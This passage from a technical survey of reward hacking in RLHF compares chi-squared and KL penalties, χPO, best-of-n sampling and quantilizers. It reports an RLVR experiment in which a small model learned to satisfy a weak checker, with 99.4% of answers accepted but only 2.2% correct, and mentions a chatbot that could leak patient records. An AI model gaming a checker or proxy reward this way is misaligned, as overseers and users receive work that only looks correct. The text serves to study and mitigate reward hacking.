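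Chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow under a new policy. If the model's mean squared error is ε² under the reference policy, its average absolute error under a policy π is at most ε · √C, where C = 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient. A chi-squared penalty is therefore a form of pessimism, like Jin and colleagues' method for learning from logged data.

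χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to training a separate reward model. DPO fits the policy directly to the labels by using β · ln(p/q) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. For the best policy under a KL penalty, this term equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces ln(p/q) with p/q + ln(p/q), which corresponds to penalising both chi-squared and KL. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy's largest ratio p/q is of order 1 + R/β under both penalties, while under KL alone it can reach order e^{R/β}. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and about 22,000.

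With n labelled pairs and a suitable β, the policy that χPO learns falls short of any comparison policy by at most order

√( C · ln(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where C belongs to the comparison policy and the hidden constant grows exponentially with R. The learner can therefore match any policy that the data cover well, even if Π also contains policies that they cover badly. DPO's data requirement can depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. If the comparison policy has C = 10 and some other policy has C = 10,000, this could mean a thousand times as much data.

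The guarantee requires Π to contain the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty. It also assumes the labels follow the true reward, so it covers errors from a small sample but not errors that people make consistently. If raters reliably prefer flattering answers, more data will only make the proxy reward flattery more reliably.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the theory to learners that collect new preferences during learning, and to a broad class of penalties for which total regret over T rounds grows only like ln T. The bound contains a constant that is 1 for the usual KL penalty, below 1 for the mixture of chi-squared and KL, and at least 1 for KL with the two policies swapped. In simulations with ten actions, the mixture also had less regret than KL.

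This is evidence about how fast the learner reaches its target, but not about how good the target is. Wu and colleagues measure regret in reward minus the penalty, so they judge each penalty by a different objective. They also assume the true reward is in the learner's reward class, which rules out the case where the proxy stays wrong.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling departs from the reference policy without training. It draws n answers from that policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. An answer can appear at most n times as often as under the reference policy, because it has n chances to be drawn. For n = 100 and proxy scores without ties, we can compare best-of-n sampling with the quantilizer that has the same largest ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference policy.

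| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 99 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Proxy value, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

The other two divergences show how much room there is for rare errors, even at a KL of 3.6 nats, which looks modest for a language model. With a correlation of 0.8 and evenly spread scores, the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a true gain of 0.45 standard deviations for n = 4. The guaranteed gain stays positive only up to n = 13.

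In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove that large n can do real damage. Suppose the proxy has a root mean square error of ε under the reference policy. All of that error might sit on one bad answer with probability 3/n, where the proxy would be too high by ε · √(n/3). Best-of-n draws this answer at least once with probability above 95%, and picks it whenever the proxy ranks it first. In their construction the regret is at least

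0.95 · ε · √(n/32).

With ε = 0.05, this is 0.08 for n = 100 and 0.27 for n = 1,000. Drawing more answers makes the result worse, although the proxy's average error hasn't changed.

Aminian and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that does not grow with n. With rewards between 0 and R, it is

e_max · (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R · √( ½ · ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n) ),

where e_max is the proxy's largest error on any answer, C₁ is one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving an answer that the proxy ranks highest, and C₂ is the same for the true reward. The two results are compatible, because the lower bound uses a different problem for each n. Its bad answer has probability 3/n, so C₁ grows with n.

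The upper bound shows why a good reference policy matters. If the best answers under each reward have probability 1%, both coefficients are 100, and a largest error of 0.01 can contribute 0.2 to the regret. The second term shrinks slowly as n grows. With R = 1, it is 1.17 for n = 100, which is too large to be useful, and 0.14 for n = 10,000.

Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version, which picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to e^{βr̂}. A smaller β makes the result depend less on the proxy's largest errors, but reduces the gain when the proxy is right. In their experiments with a small language model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n when the reward model was weak, and the softer version reduced this decline.

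### Distance without direction

Limiting a divergence from the reference policy restricts how far a policy can move, but not in which direction. Suppose an automatic checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. The reference policy gives correct answers 30% of the time, wrong answers that the checker accepts 30% of the time, and rejected answers 40% of the time. Consider one policy that gives only correct answers and another that gives only accepted wrong answers, each keeping the reference policy's proportions among the answers it gives. Both have a KL of 1.20, a chi-squared of 2.33 and a largest ratio of 3.3 relative to the reference.

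Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use this symmetry to prove an impossibility result. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a set of tests gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training record would be the same if the correct answers and the accepted wrong ones were swapped. Any update that makes the accepted wrong answers rarer would, after the swap, make the correct answers rarer instead. Therefore, no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This includes every penalty on distance from the reference policy, since such a penalty uses only the policies' probabilities.

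They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence and scored its answers with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and wrong earlier ones. They first trained the model on examples with the 30/30/40 mixture, then on the checker's reward. At the end, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

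As a remedy, Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers for correctness. They then adjust each update to make the errors they find less likely, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in acceptance. This raised the share of correct answers to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

The chi-squared bound does not contradict the impossibility result, because its correlation ρ is also information about the true reward. In the 30/30/40 example, we would find a correlation of 0.53 between acceptance and correctness by labelling the reference policy's answers. The bound then guarantees an improvement for a policy with 100% acceptance only if its chi-squared is below 0.93. A policy that raises correct and wrong accepted answers in proportion, to 50% each, has a chi-squared of 0.67, which is within the limit. The limit excludes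 the policy that is always wrong, but it also excludes the best policy, which is always correct.

### A weak reference policy

The limits that keep rare harm rare also restrict how often a policy can succeed at tasks the reference policy rarely solves. If the reference policy solves a hard puzzle once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with M = 100 solves it at most once in 10,000. To solve it half the time, a policy needs a probability ratio of 500,000 and a chi-squared of about 250,000, but a KL of only 6.2 nats. A KL limit is therefore more permissive towards exceptional solutions, but also towards exceptional errors, because the divergence does not distinguish between them.

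When no good reference policy exists, one can try to repair the proxy instead. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, show people its runs beside runs of a reference policy, and ask which are better. They then learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeat. The method is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already matches people's choices. Elsewhere, it favors lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy gives too much reward.

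The reference policy can be mediocre here, because the method uses it for comparison and not to limit what the new policy can do. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. But it can correct an error only if the error appears in the runs people see and they recognise it as an error.

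### Could a value distance replace these limits?

A limit on value distance would be easier to check than a limit on divergence, and it would leave the policy free to change in ways that don't affect the reward. But if the distance is measured with the proxy, the limit would be useless, because it would cap the improvement we are training for and still allow π4 from the four-answer example, which gives harmful answers even though its proxy distance from π1 is 0.

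A limit defined by a second reward makes more sense. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximises one group's reward, with a KL penalty, while requiring a minimum value under another group's reward. It also describes a relative version, in which the value under the second reward must exceed the reference policy's by a chosen amount. A negative amount would allow a limited loss. The relative version suits preference data, because adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt changes a policy's absolute value but not the preferences or the difference in value between policies.

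This protects the second group's average reward over all prompts, though not its reward on every prompt. Latham and Moharrami point out that if the assumed form of the reward is wrong, the resulting error may not disappear with more data. The constraint also covers only the specified reward, so a medical chatbot with a limit on loss of accuracy could still start leaking patients' records if the accuracy reward ignores privacy.

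Limiting the reward-class distance could protect against more kinds of harm. For the class of all rewards between 0 and 1, this distance is total variation, which treats an increase in harmful answers from 0% to 5% the same as one from 50% to 55%. The chi-squared and ratio limits are more sensitive to the first increase because the rewards they protect against depend on the reference policy's behaviour. The square root of chi-squared is the largest value distance over all rewards whose standard deviation under the reference policy is at most 1. The largest ratio is the new policy's highest expected cost over all non-negative costs that average at most 1 under the reference policy. Sriperumbudur and colleagues' result that chi-squared is not a reward-class distance still holds, because it concerns a class that does not depend on the two policies.
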